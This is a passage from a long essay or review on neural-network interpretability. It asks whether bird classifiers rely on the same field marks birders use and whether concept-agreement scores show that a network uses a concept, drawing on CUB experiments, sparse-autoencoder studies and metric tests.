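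The study supports the idea that people can learn from a network's concepts. It doesn't show that they need new words to do it, because the grandmasters never received a name for any concept.

### Concepts that nobody could learn

Teaching can't close the gap if a network relies on concepts beyond human understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls these "alien concepts". They affect what the model does but can't be translated into terms that people understand, even with effort and good explanations. A concept that people merely haven't learned yet doesn't count, so the concepts that the grandmasters learned were not alien.

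Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behaviour. They call a more general version the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. The principle allows people as much time, and as many memory aids and other tools, as they need. They compare the idea to universal computation, in which any universal machine can run any other machine's program. They offer no arguments for the principle, and they leave later researchers to define which systems it covers.

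Evidence against the conjecture would be a feature that intervention shows the model's behaviour depends on, but that capable people still can't use to predict the model's responses to new cases after long and varied teaching. One such feature would count against the strong form, while the case against the weak form would need enough of these features to account for most of the model's important behaviour. The conjecture is hard to refute by experiment because a defender could still say that the teaching was poor, at least until someone states how much teaching is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against the weak form should lead researchers in mechanistic interpretability to consider changing direction.

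People might be able to learn what a network represents even when its features are unfamiliar. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations", but the result only shows that familiar concepts are harder to find there.

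The same caution applies to the features in which people found no common theme when they looked at 64 pictures, since nobody tried to teach them one. The concepts that Schut and colleagues discarded don't count as alien either, because the test used earlier versions of AlphaZero, not people. Better candidates for alien concepts are the faint image patterns that classifiers can use but people can't see. Someone who can't see such a pattern in any photograph wouldn't learn it from more examples. But a tool that exaggerated the pattern might help, and the conjecture allows for tools.

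### Whether people need new words

Some critics think we already have all the words we need, since people can often describe something new by combining things they already know. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that this may be possible for any concept, but say the descriptions could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

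The Gemma results partly support the critics, since long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average and the new words closed only a little more. But people had defined all seven qualities in ordinary language before training began, so it isn't surprising that ordinary language could describe them again.

Schut and colleagues tried to relate AlphaZero's concepts to ones that people had labelled, by linking concepts that tended to occur in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig* through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". In tests on two concepts, students who learned one did better on concepts linked to it than on unlinked ones. But the map contained about 180,000 links, 29% of all those possible, which is too many for a concise description.

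A new word is most useful to people who will use it often. Developers who examine the same classifier every day could save a lot of time by naming its features. A birdwatcher who wants to check one photograph would have to learn the word first, so a longer description in familiar terms would probably serve her better.

Other critics expect the gap to close without teaching, because larger models trained on more data will come to share our concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap, since we don't yet know how to do what they do. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's size hardly affected its agreement with people, which is also evidence against the critics' prediction. But superhuman performance doesn't necessarily require new concepts. AlphaZero may find some moves by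 searching further ahead with familiar ideas, and a bird classifier could beat an expert by measuring a familiar field mark more precisely.

A concept may also be teachable to some people but too hard for most of those who need the explanation. Schut and colleagues chose some of the strongest players in the world because they were the most likely to understand AlphaZero's concepts. An amateur might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

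### Telling a concept from its neighbours

Someone who learns a machine concept from examples may learn a similar concept instead. For example, a birdwatcher could mistake the variable m = b − w, which depends on both the belly and the wing bar, for "yellow belly". She would still predict m very well on ordinary photographs of the two waxwings.

To detect her mistake, we need a picture that fits one concept but not the other, such as a Bohemian Waxwing with its wing bar edited out. A good test would therefore start with a list of likely misunderstandings and include such pictures for each one. We should score her predictions against the feature's actual activations, because another person's labels could contain the same misunderstanding.

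The chess puzzles didn't test whether grandmasters had learned the concept, because a grandmaster could find AlphaZero's move by calculation or for some other reason. Some may also have learned the concept but chosen another move. In their comments on the final puzzles, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose a different one. It would have been more informative to show them new positions, including some that looked similar but didn't activate the concept, and ask which ones involved it.

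Getting the right behaviour from a model doesn't show that a person has understood it either. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to mean "one sentence long", its suggestions included "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", because they have similar effects on models but people see no connection between them. A user who got short answers by asking for "lack" might think she had understood the word when she had learned only one of its effects.

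No finite test can rule out every neighbouring concept, and this is also true when one birder teaches another. Marconato and colleagues observe that an approximate match is often good enough for communication between people. For a birdwatcher, the differences worth testing are those that would change her judgement about a bird she might see.

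## Do bird classifiers rely on the parts that distinguish species?

Many researchers expect an accurate bird classifier to rely on the same parts of the bird that birders do. If they are right, explanations in familiar terms will usually be faithful, and bird classifiers will have few new concepts to teach us. The argument has four steps:

1. Similar species differ mainly in a few visible parts.
2. An accurate classifier must use whatever separates them.
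3. Its features should therefore lie on those parts.
4. An explanation that finds features on those parts is probably right.

Papers seldom state all four steps, but many rely on some of them. *PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the claim that distinguishing similar categories "often requires recognizing specific object parts". *Classification-Specific Parts for Improving Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of two species that differ only in a spot on the head, and argues that a feature covering the head would help separate them.

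Some papers also compare the result with what experts say. *Revisiting Pose-Normalization for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Recognition* (2020) assumes that each kind of bird probably has "a set of particularly distinguishable part attributes", and describes a network that keeps separate features for each body part. The researchers removed one part's features at a time, measured how far accuracy fell for each species, and compared the results for three species with a field guide. They found that the results "largely conform to expert judgments". *Human-Understandable Decision Making for Visual Recognition* (2021) reports similar agreement with Wikipedia's descriptions of birds. But for one of its examples, the Grasshopper Sparrow, the experts' list consists of the crown, face, breast, belly and tail. Those parts make up most of the bird, so almost any result would agree with the list.

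Both of these networks were also designed to work with parts, whereas an ordinary classifier can use anything in the photograph. In *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques*, Maji describes a network trained on birds in which some units respond to particular beak shapes, as we would expect if the argument is right. But he warns that when a network learns from category labels alone, "semantic alignment is not guaranteed".

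### High accuracy can hide confused species

A classifier can be accurate overall without separating the two species we care about. Suppose it identifies 140 of CUB's 200 species perfectly. The other 60 form 30 pairs of lookalikes, and it guesses within each pair. Its accuracy is

(140 + 60 × ½) / 200 = 85%,

which is about what an ordinary ResNet-50 achieves on CUB. This classifier would need none of the marks that distinguish the lookalikes. Before we infer anything about the marks that separate two species, we should therefore check that the network separates them. The network in *Less Is More* passes this check for the waxwings, but many papers report only the overall figure.

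### Habitat as a cue

A network that separates two species may rely on something other than the bird, such as the background of the photograph. Species live in different places, so the background is often a clue.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured how much the background affects bird classifiers. They took large pretrained networks and trained the final layer of each to name CUB's 200 species. They then tested the networks on the original photographs, on the photographs with the background blanked out, and on Waterbirds, a dataset that places CUB's birds on backgrounds from unrelated pictures of scenes.

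| Network | Original photographs | Background blanked out | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 88.00% | 77.52% | 65.96% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 89.20% | 87.69% | 76.65% |
| ViT-L (larger vision transformer) | 89.79% | 88.91% | 80.76% |

All three networks still identified most of the birds, so much of their evidence must come from the bird itself. But replacing the background lowered accuracy more than removing it did, as we would expect if the new scenery counted as evidence for the wrong species.

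Habitat explains only part of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers blanked out the replaced backgrounds, ConvNeXt-B reached only 68.51%, compared with 77.52% when they blanked out the originals. Something else must also have caused errors, such as the edges of the pasted birds or mistakes in the computer-drawn outlines.

Aniraj and colleagues trained the final layer of ViT-L on pictures with the background blanked out. The network then scored 91.06% on pictures of the same kind, better than the original network scored on whole photographs. This supports the idea that a bird's visible parts are enough to separate the species. But we can't infer from this that a network uses only those parts, because networks trained on whole photographs used the background anyway.

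Bird classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs but rely on the background to different degrees. Training all of ViT-B's layers instead of only the last one barely changed its accuracy on CUB, which stayed at about 89%, but lowered its accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds from about 77% to 68%.

Average accuracy can also hide the use of habitat. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a model on the easier task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, using 1,000 Waterbirds pictures. The model scored 84.7% on whole pictures and 84.1% when the researchers kept the bird and filled in the rest with an average colour. From these figures, the background seems not to matter. But the results look very different when we separate landbirds by their background:

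| What the model saw | Landbirds over land | Landbirds over water |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.6% | 70.5% |
| Bird only | 88.7% | 78.1% |
| Background only | 90.6% | 30.3% |

Removing the background made the model worse on images where the scenery suited the bird and better on images where it didn't, so its average performance barely changed.

With the background blanked out, a classifier can still use the bird's pose, outline and overall texture instead of field marks. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, provide some evidence about how much these add. They divided each bird into six parts and had a network process each part without access to the others. The network reached 89.2% accuracy on CUB, and 90.0% when it could also compare parts in pairs. The gain was larger, at 2.9 percentage points, on the quarter of pictures where single parts were most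 ambiguous. So a network can identify most CUB birds from separate parts, but one given the whole bird can still use its overall appearance.

### When one part is enough

Field guides list several marks because a birder may see only part of the bird, or see it in poor light. Training puts less pressure on a classifier to learn them all. Once it can reliably identify the species from one mark, the loss is low, and learning another would reduce it very little.

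van der Klis and colleagues designed their network with this problem in mind. They expected the most informative part, such as a bird's head, to discourage the network from learning from other parts by making them unnecessary. During training, they therefore hid some parts' features at random, so that the network couldn't always depend on the same one. Researchers have found the head standing in for other parts in concept models too.

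*Part-Stacked CNN for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2015) reports 57% accuracy on CUB's 200 species from the crown alone, compared with about 76% from the whole bird and all 15 parts. The beak alone gave only 10%, though birders depend on it to separate some species, such as the Blue Grosbeak and the Indigo Bunting. Parts can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a network, but an average over 200 species doesn't show which part matters for a particular pair.

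The argument from distinguishing parts should work best where species differ only in their parts. *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses computer graphics to create 50 such species. They all have the same plain body, but each has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. There are 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail, which allow 2,592 combinations. The background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary at random, so they carry no information about the species.

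The researchers can also remove a part cleanly by rendering the bird without it. They included incomplete birds in the training pictures, so a missing part is not unusual input for the network. If the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of those species as correct.

Even in this world, an accurate network doesn't have to use all five parts. Because the researchers used only 50 of the possible combinations, a species can often be identified from a few of its parts. If no other species has the same combination of tail and wings, for example, a network could ignore the beak, eyes and feet and still identify the species every time. Hesse and colleagues call a subset like this a sufficient part set, and one species can have several. When they test whether an explanation is complete, they compare it with the sufficient set it matches best, since any of these sets is enough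 to identify the species.

### Two cues that can replace each other

Removing a part can leave the answer unchanged even though the network uses that part, if another part provides the same information.

Suppose a network tells Cedar from Bohemian Waxwings by two marks, the yellow belly and the white undertail. Let b be 1 if the yellow belly is visible and 0 if it isn't, and let t be the same for the white undertail. Let d be the score for Cedar minus the score for Bohemian, so the network answers "Cedar" whenever d is above zero. Here are two ways it might combine the marks:

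- It adds them: d = 4b + 4t − 3.
- It uses whichever signal is stronger: d = 6 × max(b, t) − 3.

If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of Cedar is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). For a photograph of a Cedar Waxwing, this gives:

| Marks visible | Adding the marks | Using the stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | d = 5, probability 0.99 | d = 3, probability 0.95 |
| Belly only | d = 1, probability 0.73 | d = 3, probability 0.95 |
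| Undertail only | d = 1, probability 0.73 | d = 3, probability 0.95 |
| Neither | d = −3, probability 0.05 | d = −3, probability 0.05 |

The network misclassifies every Cedar Waxwing when both the belly and the undertail are hidden, but hiding either one alone never changes its answer. A researcher who measured accuracy after removing one mark at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

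If the network adds the signals from the two marks, hiding either one lowers the score from 5 to 1, so the researcher can detect their influence. If it uses only the stronger signal, hiding one mark leaves even the score unchanged, and she has to hide both together to detect their influence.

Some of the FunnyBirds tests have this weakness. They count a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the score for the species by less than 5%, so a network that used the stronger of two parts' signals would appear to need neither part. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes a simplified network that handles each part separately. Testing every combination of parts would avoid this assumption. That takes 2⁵ = 32 pictures for a bird with five removable parts, but 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for a bird with the 15 parts used in CUB.

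They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including attribution maps for three ordinary classifiers. The methods tended to find the important areas, but none reliably measured how much each part mattered. They also examined 1,000 patches from the explanations of ProtoPNet, the early prototype network. Only 510 showed a part that also appeared in the matching prototype, and 26.3% touched none of the five parts. So even when species differ only in their parts, a network's explanations may highlight something other than those parts.

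### A feature on the right part

An attribution map that highlights a Cedar Waxwing's belly doesn't show which of the belly's traits the network responds to. The feature behind the map could even respond to something elsewhere in the picture, because a network's layers mix information from different places.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a pretrained vision transformer's activations at one part of a bird, such as the head, to predict the attributes of other parts. In DINOv3, a recent network, activations on the head predicted the wing's attributes almost as well as activations on the wing did, and vice versa. The title refers to metonymy, the figure of speech in which a thing stands for something associated with it, because the activations on each part carried information about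 the whole bird.

There is an innocent explanation for some of this. If birds with black heads usually have black wings, then an honest record of the head would help to predict the wing. To separate this from leakage, the researchers calculated

part specificity = accuracy from the right part − accuracy from the other parts,

where they measured accuracy by average precision. They did this once with the ordinary activations and once after hiding everything except the part before the network processed the picture. Hiding the rest of the bird makes leakage impossible but leaves the real correlations in place. It made the right part stand out much more clearly from the wrong ones, so a good deal of the original overlap was leakage.

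If beak colour and leg colour go together in the training photographs, a network can learn to encode both in a beak feature. An attribution map would then highlight the beak even when leg colour determined the classification.

Tomczyk and colleagues found that leakage affects the answers of networks that are supposed to reason part by part. They examined five such classifiers, each of which reports how much evidence it found in each region of a bird. The researchers removed one region at a time and calculated how much of its evidence remained:

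retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

Here eₙ(x) is the evidence credited to region n in the full picture, and eₙ(x₋ₙ) is the evidence still credited to it after its pixels are removed. If a network gives the belly 5 points, and still gives it 4 after a flat grey patch replaces the belly, the network has retained 80% of the evidence.

When a part was removed from the picture, the five classifiers retained between 62% and 108% of the evidence credited to it, depending on the network and on whether the researchers filled the gap with a flat colour, a blurred copy or noise. Some of this could be a response to the filling, since a blurred yellow belly is still yellow. But the researchers' own network, which can't mix information between parts, retained only about 6% with a flat colour and 19% with a blurred copy. Most of the evidence credited to a part in the other networks must therefore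 have come from elsewhere in the picture.

The explanations also poorly predicted the effect of removing a part. For each of the five networks, the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was at most 0.34, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. For the researchers' own network, it was 0.94.

They then had the five networks process each region in isolation. The accuracy of PDiscoFormer, a transformer-based successor to PDiscoNet, fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Part of this drop probably occurred because isolated parts were unfamiliar to the network, since retraining its last layers under the same conditions brought accuracy back to 85.1%. The isolated parts contained nearly enough information to match the original accuracy, but the original network had learned to depend on information mixed across regions.

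Information about habitat can spread to features at the bird's location in the same way. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared a classifier's activations for pairs of pictures that differed in one cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's influence on the answer this removed. It removed most of the influence in earlier layers but little in later ones, where the cue still affected the answer and the difference in activations had spread beyond the cue's location. When the cue is the background, much of the rest of the picture is the bird, so a deep feature at a waxwing's belly may carry information about the branch behind it.

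### Comparisons with where people look

If networks use the parts that distinguish species, their attribution maps should resemble records of where people look when they try to distinguish the same species. Rong, Xu and colleagues collected such records for all of CUB in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021). Their 25 participants, who knew little about birds, compared pictures of two similar species for as long as they liked. They then had three seconds to look at a new picture and decide which of the two species it showed, while a camera tracked their eyes.

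People didn't always focus on the same parts of a bird that the network's maps emphasized. For one bird with a yellow head and black wings, people concentrated on white feathers in the wing, while the maps for a ResNet-50 emphasized the head.

To find out which regions were more informative, Rong and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that people had looked at most, blanked out the rest, and trained a new network on the result. It reached 81% accuracy, compared with 85.58% for a network trained on full pictures. When they used the ResNet-50's attribution maps to select the pixels instead, accuracy was only about 70%. A small part of each picture was therefore nearly enough to identify the species, and the pixels people looked at were more informative than those selected using the maps.

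This doesn't show exactly what the original ResNet-50 used. It may have relied on less informative regions than people did, or the maps may have misplaced the regions it relied on. Each person also had to separate only two species, while the network had to separate 200.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares maps from three kinds of network with where people looked in the CUB test pictures. The correlation column shows how closely the two matched, where 1 is a perfect match.

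| Network | Accuracy | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer | 87.6% | 0.60 |
| Vision Mamba, which reads a picture as a sequence of patches | 84.3% | 0.13 |

ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba were almost equally accurate, but their attribution maps were very different. Accuracy therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a network relies on the same regions as people. However, each kind of network required a different attribution method, so some of the difference between the maps may come from the methods.

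A high correlation isn't good evidence that a network uses field marks, either. The ResNet-50's maps tended to cover the whole body or the head, while the vision transformer's more often picked out the beak or a colour pattern on the wing. The transformer's maps look more like the field marks a birder would list, but they matched the gaze records less well. People look mostly at the bird, so a map that covers all of it will correlate well with the gaze records without identifying any particular mark.

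### Explanations that name the right marks

Some classifiers use written descriptions, such as "blue wings and tail with black banding and white tips", to avoid the uncertainty of heat maps. If the description fits the bird and the classifier names it correctly, it seems natural to conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by those marks.

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, show how wrong this can be. They tested an earlier classifier built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. The classifier compares a photograph with prompts containing each species' name and a description of its features, then chooses the species whose text fits best. The researchers removed the names from the prompts and, in a separate test, swapped the descriptions between species. They ran the same tests on their own classifier, PEEB, which matches 12 parts of the bird with 12 descriptions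 and never uses the name.

| Classifier | Correct descriptions | Descriptions from other species |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier, with species names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Earlier classifier, without species names | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB | 64.33% | 0.88% |

Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. The earlier classifier depended almost entirely on the names. In one example, it correctly identified a Blue Jay when given the description of a dove with "pinkish or reddish legs and feet". With the correct description, its explanation would have suggested that it recognized the bird by its features, even though it gave the same answer with the wrong description.

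PEEB does depend on its descriptions. In one example, it mistook a picture of an Eastern Bluebird, a species missing from its list, for an Indigo Bunting. The researchers then added the bluebird by copying the bunting's 12 descriptions and changing only those for the throat and wings, based on All About Birds. The new descriptions fitted the picture better than the bunting's, by 0.13 for the throat and 0.17 for the wings, and PEEB changed its answer to Eastern Bluebird. The other ten descriptions were identical, so these two account for the whole change.

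Even so, the network may not use PEEB's descriptions the way a reader would. The language model GPT-4 wrote them, and the researchers checked 20 species and found that on average 45% of the descriptions were inaccurate. PEEB had trained on pictures paired with such descriptions, so it could have learned to use a false one as a code for the species. This can't fully explain PEEB's accuracy, because it also identified 41.74% of the birds correctly in a test on species it had never trained on. But a system can evidently name many birds correctly while attributing its answers to marks the birds don't have.

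### What the argument supports

A new and accurate bird classifier can reasonably be expected to get much of its evidence from the bird, and to have some features that respond to traits birders would recognise. This expectation helps in deciding what to test first, but it does not establish that a particular network uses the yellow belly of a Cedar Waxwing. Networks with almost the same accuracy can differ in how much they use the background, and probably in which parts of the bird they use.

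To find out whether a particular network relies on the parts that distinguish species, a researcher has to test that network. She could first confirm that it separates Cedar Waxwings from Bohemian Waxwings, then change the belly from yellow to grey in photographs of Cedar Waxwings and leave everything else alone. If the score for Cedar Waxwing falls, the network uses the belly's colour. If the score doesn't change, she should repeat the test with the undertail hidden and the background replaced, in case either of them kept the score up.

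## Does a high agreement score show that a network uses a concept?

A high agreement score is not enough to show that a network uses a concept, although computing one from existing labels takes far less work than editing photographs and rerunning the network. Suppose one of a network's features closely overlaps the outlined yellow bellies of Cedar Waxwings. The network may well use yellow bellies, but the score could also be high by luck, or because the metric is too lenient to distinguish "yellow belly" from "bird". The feature might respond to something that usually accompanies a yellow belly, or it might respond to yellow bellies without affecting the network's answer.

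### Matches that arise by chance

Researchers usually score a concept by its best match among many features. Suppose a map that has nothing to do with yellow bellies still has a 1% chance of overlapping them well enough to count as a match. If the maps are independent, the chance that at least one of n maps matches is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each map has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 10% for ten maps and about 95% for 300, the sizes of the condensed and full sets in *Less Is More*. For a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 dictionary entries, the chance is 91% even if each entry has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match.

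The real risk is lower than this, because maps from the same network often highlight the same thing and so aren't independent. But averaging over many photographs doesn't necessarily remove the effect of chance. *Less Is More* chose the best map separately for each photograph, so a different map could score well by chance each time.

Researchers can choose the feature using half the photographs and score it on the other half, where a lucky match will rarely hold up. But a feature can pass this test even if training didn't produce it. Yellow is already present in the pixels, so even a network with random weights could have a direction that consistently responds to yellow. To find out how much of a score comes from training, researchers have to repeat the whole search on something untrained, such as a network with random weights, and compare the results.

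### Comparisons with random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained language models with versions whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both. Another language model then described a sample of the features and used each description to judge where in a text the feature was active. In the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for these judgments overlapped between the random and trained versions. The trained version had a clearer advantage in small models.

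The descriptions of the random models' features may have been correct, since many of those features responded to just one word or a few, which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, which an autoencoder can then recover. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the scores didn't reflect this difference.

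Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed random values in either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds each feature's direction, and trained the rest.

One of Korznikov and colleagues' tests closely resembles an agreement score. For each concept, such as a person's profession, they found the feature whose activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, then used that feature to predict the concept. At one setting, a fully trained autoencoder reached 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An autoencoder with random directions also reached 70%, and one with a random encoder reached 65%. They point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

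Their most striking comparison is less damaging than it looks. A third kind of autoencoder, whose directions had to stay close to random starting points, nearly matched the trained one on every test. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This still allows a direction

v = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting point and u is any direction at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between v and u is 0.6, while two random directions in this model would typically have one of about 0.02. The autoencoder therefore had plenty of room to learn. When the directions were completely random, some results were clearly worse. For example, the share of variation in the activations that one type of autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

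Trained autoencoders can also miss most of the features they are meant to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones.

For birds, the comparison is more favourable to agreement scores. Klotz and colleagues matched autoencoder features to CUB's attributes, using activations from two trained vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2. An untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 entries, as we would expect from chance matches. The researchers therefore subtracted it:

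adjusted score = score of the trained autoencoder − score of an untrained one of the same size.

On CLIP's activations, the trained autoencoders had clearly higher agreement scores than the untrained one. A popular measure that uses no labels and instead checks how similar a feature's most activating pictures are barely distinguished them. So human labels provide information that some other measures miss. But all the autoencoders received activations from a trained vision network, so this comparison can't show how much of the agreement came from training that network.

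### Metrics that accept the wrong concept

A metric can give a high score to a concept that is too broad or too narrow, even when chance plays no part. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
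|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure gives "pet" the same score as "animal", and the second gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat". Only IoU, calculated here over whole pictures rather than pixels, gives "pet" the single highest score.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any metric. Both start with the labels for a concept that describes a unit well. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random pictures until the number of positive labels roughly doubles, which makes the concept too broad. The metric's score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations.

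Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, IoU and the F1 score. F1 is closely related to IoU and always ranks descriptions in the same order. If A is the set of pictures that activate a feature and C is the set with the concept, then

F1 = 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|).

Most of the other metrics failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a feature activates on all 60 photographs of one species in CUB and on none of the other 11,728. If we wrongly label another 60 photographs as that species, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.5%, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoders make this problem worse because most of their features are rarely active.

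Researchers often name a feature by checking only its strongest examples, but this method failed the extra-labels test every time. If the ten strongest examples all show yellow bellies, they also all show bellies and birds. PIP-Net's purity score has the same weakness because it counts how many of a prototype's ten best patches contain the same body part.

Adding some random examples isn't always enough to fix this. Correlation passed both tests when the researchers sampled pictures uniformly, but failed the extra-labels test when half the sample consisted of the strongest examples. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a similar mixture in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* to score features on CUB and two other image collections. A language model described each feature, then predicted its activations on five of the strongest pictures and five random ones. The scores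 didn't correlate with standard measures of autoencoder quality, which didn't correlate with each other either. This is a good reason not to rely on any single measure, but it doesn't show that the new score is the right one, since that score may rate broad descriptions too highly.

The agreement scores in *Less Is More* and in the work of Klotz and colleagues use IoU and F1, so this objection does not apply to them. But Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as "necessary (not sufficient)" for a reliable metric. Even when IoU measures overlap correctly, the best of 300 matches can still be due to chance. Oikarinen and colleagues also chose to study only explanations of which inputs activate a unit, so a metric can pass their tests without measuring how the unit affects the network's output.

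### Features that respond to something else

In ordinary photographs of the two waxwings, belly colour and the wing bar occur together, so a feature that responds only to the wing bar could match the belly labels almost perfectly. As with the variable m = b − w, only pictures in which one trait changes without the other would reveal that the feature does not respond to belly colour.

Klotz and colleagues matched features to CUB's labels, then tested the matched features on such pictures. For the matching, they counted a feature as present in a photograph if its activation was above zero, and compared its presence with each attribute using F1. Because an autoencoder may split one attribute across several features, they also matched attributes to small groups of features. They found the feature that best fit the attribute, set aside the photographs it accounted for, and looked for another feature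 that fit the rest. They stopped at three features, or earlier if adding one didn't improve F1.

For example, suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One feature is active on 40 of them and on no others, so its F1 is 2 × 40/(40 + 100) = 0.57. Another is active on 50 of the remaining 60 and on ten photographs of birds without stripes. If we count the attribute as present when either feature is active, we count it in 100 photographs and are right about 90, so F1 rises to 2 × 90/(100 + 100) = 0.9. Groups of features combined in this way consistently matched the attributes better than single features did.

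To test whether the matched features responded to the attributes themselves, the researchers used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted. They gave the model the original photograph and another showing the desired trait, and told it to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 pairs of original and edited photographs remained, covering 43 attributes. When the researchers rechecked a sample of pairs that the classifier hadn't flagged, they rejected 10.7%.

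They then measured how the matched features responded:

response score = Δadd − Δrem

Δadd is the average change in the group of features matched to the added attribute, and Δrem is the average change in the group matched to the removed attribute. A group counts as 1 if any of its features is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose researchers edit 100 images to change a solid breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" group turns on in 30 cases and off in 5, so Δadd is 0.25. The "solid" group turns off in 20 cases and never turns on, so Δrem is −0.20. The response score is Δadd − Δrem = 0.25 − (−0.20) = 0.45, out of a possible 2.

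This test clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and random activations, which scored close to zero. It also showed that better agreement with labels doesn't always mean a better response to the attribute. TopK autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features, here 32, to be active for each picture. On CLIP's activations, their adjusted agreement with CUB's attributes generally rose as the dictionary grew and was highest at 2,048 entries. Their response score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A researcher who chose the dictionary size by agreement alone would have picked one whose features responded poorly to the attributes they supposedly represented.

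Features that detect species could explain some of this. A feature that activates only on Song Sparrows would match the label "striped breast" fairly well, because Song Sparrows have striped breasts, but adding stripes to another bird wouldn't activate it. Larger dictionaries have more room for such narrow features. Klotz and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In two other types of autoencoder, however, the response score followed agreement closely, and in a fourth type it stayed roughly level when the researchers matched groups of features. With DINOv2, the TopK decline was shallower, and one type had its highest response score at the largest dictionary sizes. Dictionary size therefore isn't a problem in itself, but agreement and response may not rise together.

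Klotz and colleagues also checked whether groups of features matched to other attributes stayed the same after an edit. On average, about 21% of these groups turned on or off even though their attributes hadn't changed. The researchers consider this rate low, but it's high enough to matter to someone interpreting a single photograph. It matters less for the response score, because random changes in opposite directions would tend to cancel out.

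Some mismatches are visible in the photographs. For "orange upperparts", the matched features picked out several birds that were orange underneath. The features seemed to respond to orange plumage anywhere on the bird, so "orange upperparts" would be too specific a name.

### Finding out what drives a feature

An agreement score based on IoU rests on the assumption that a feature responds to whatever is in the region where it is active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found exceptions in CLIP. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced its activation back to the input and found that it depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

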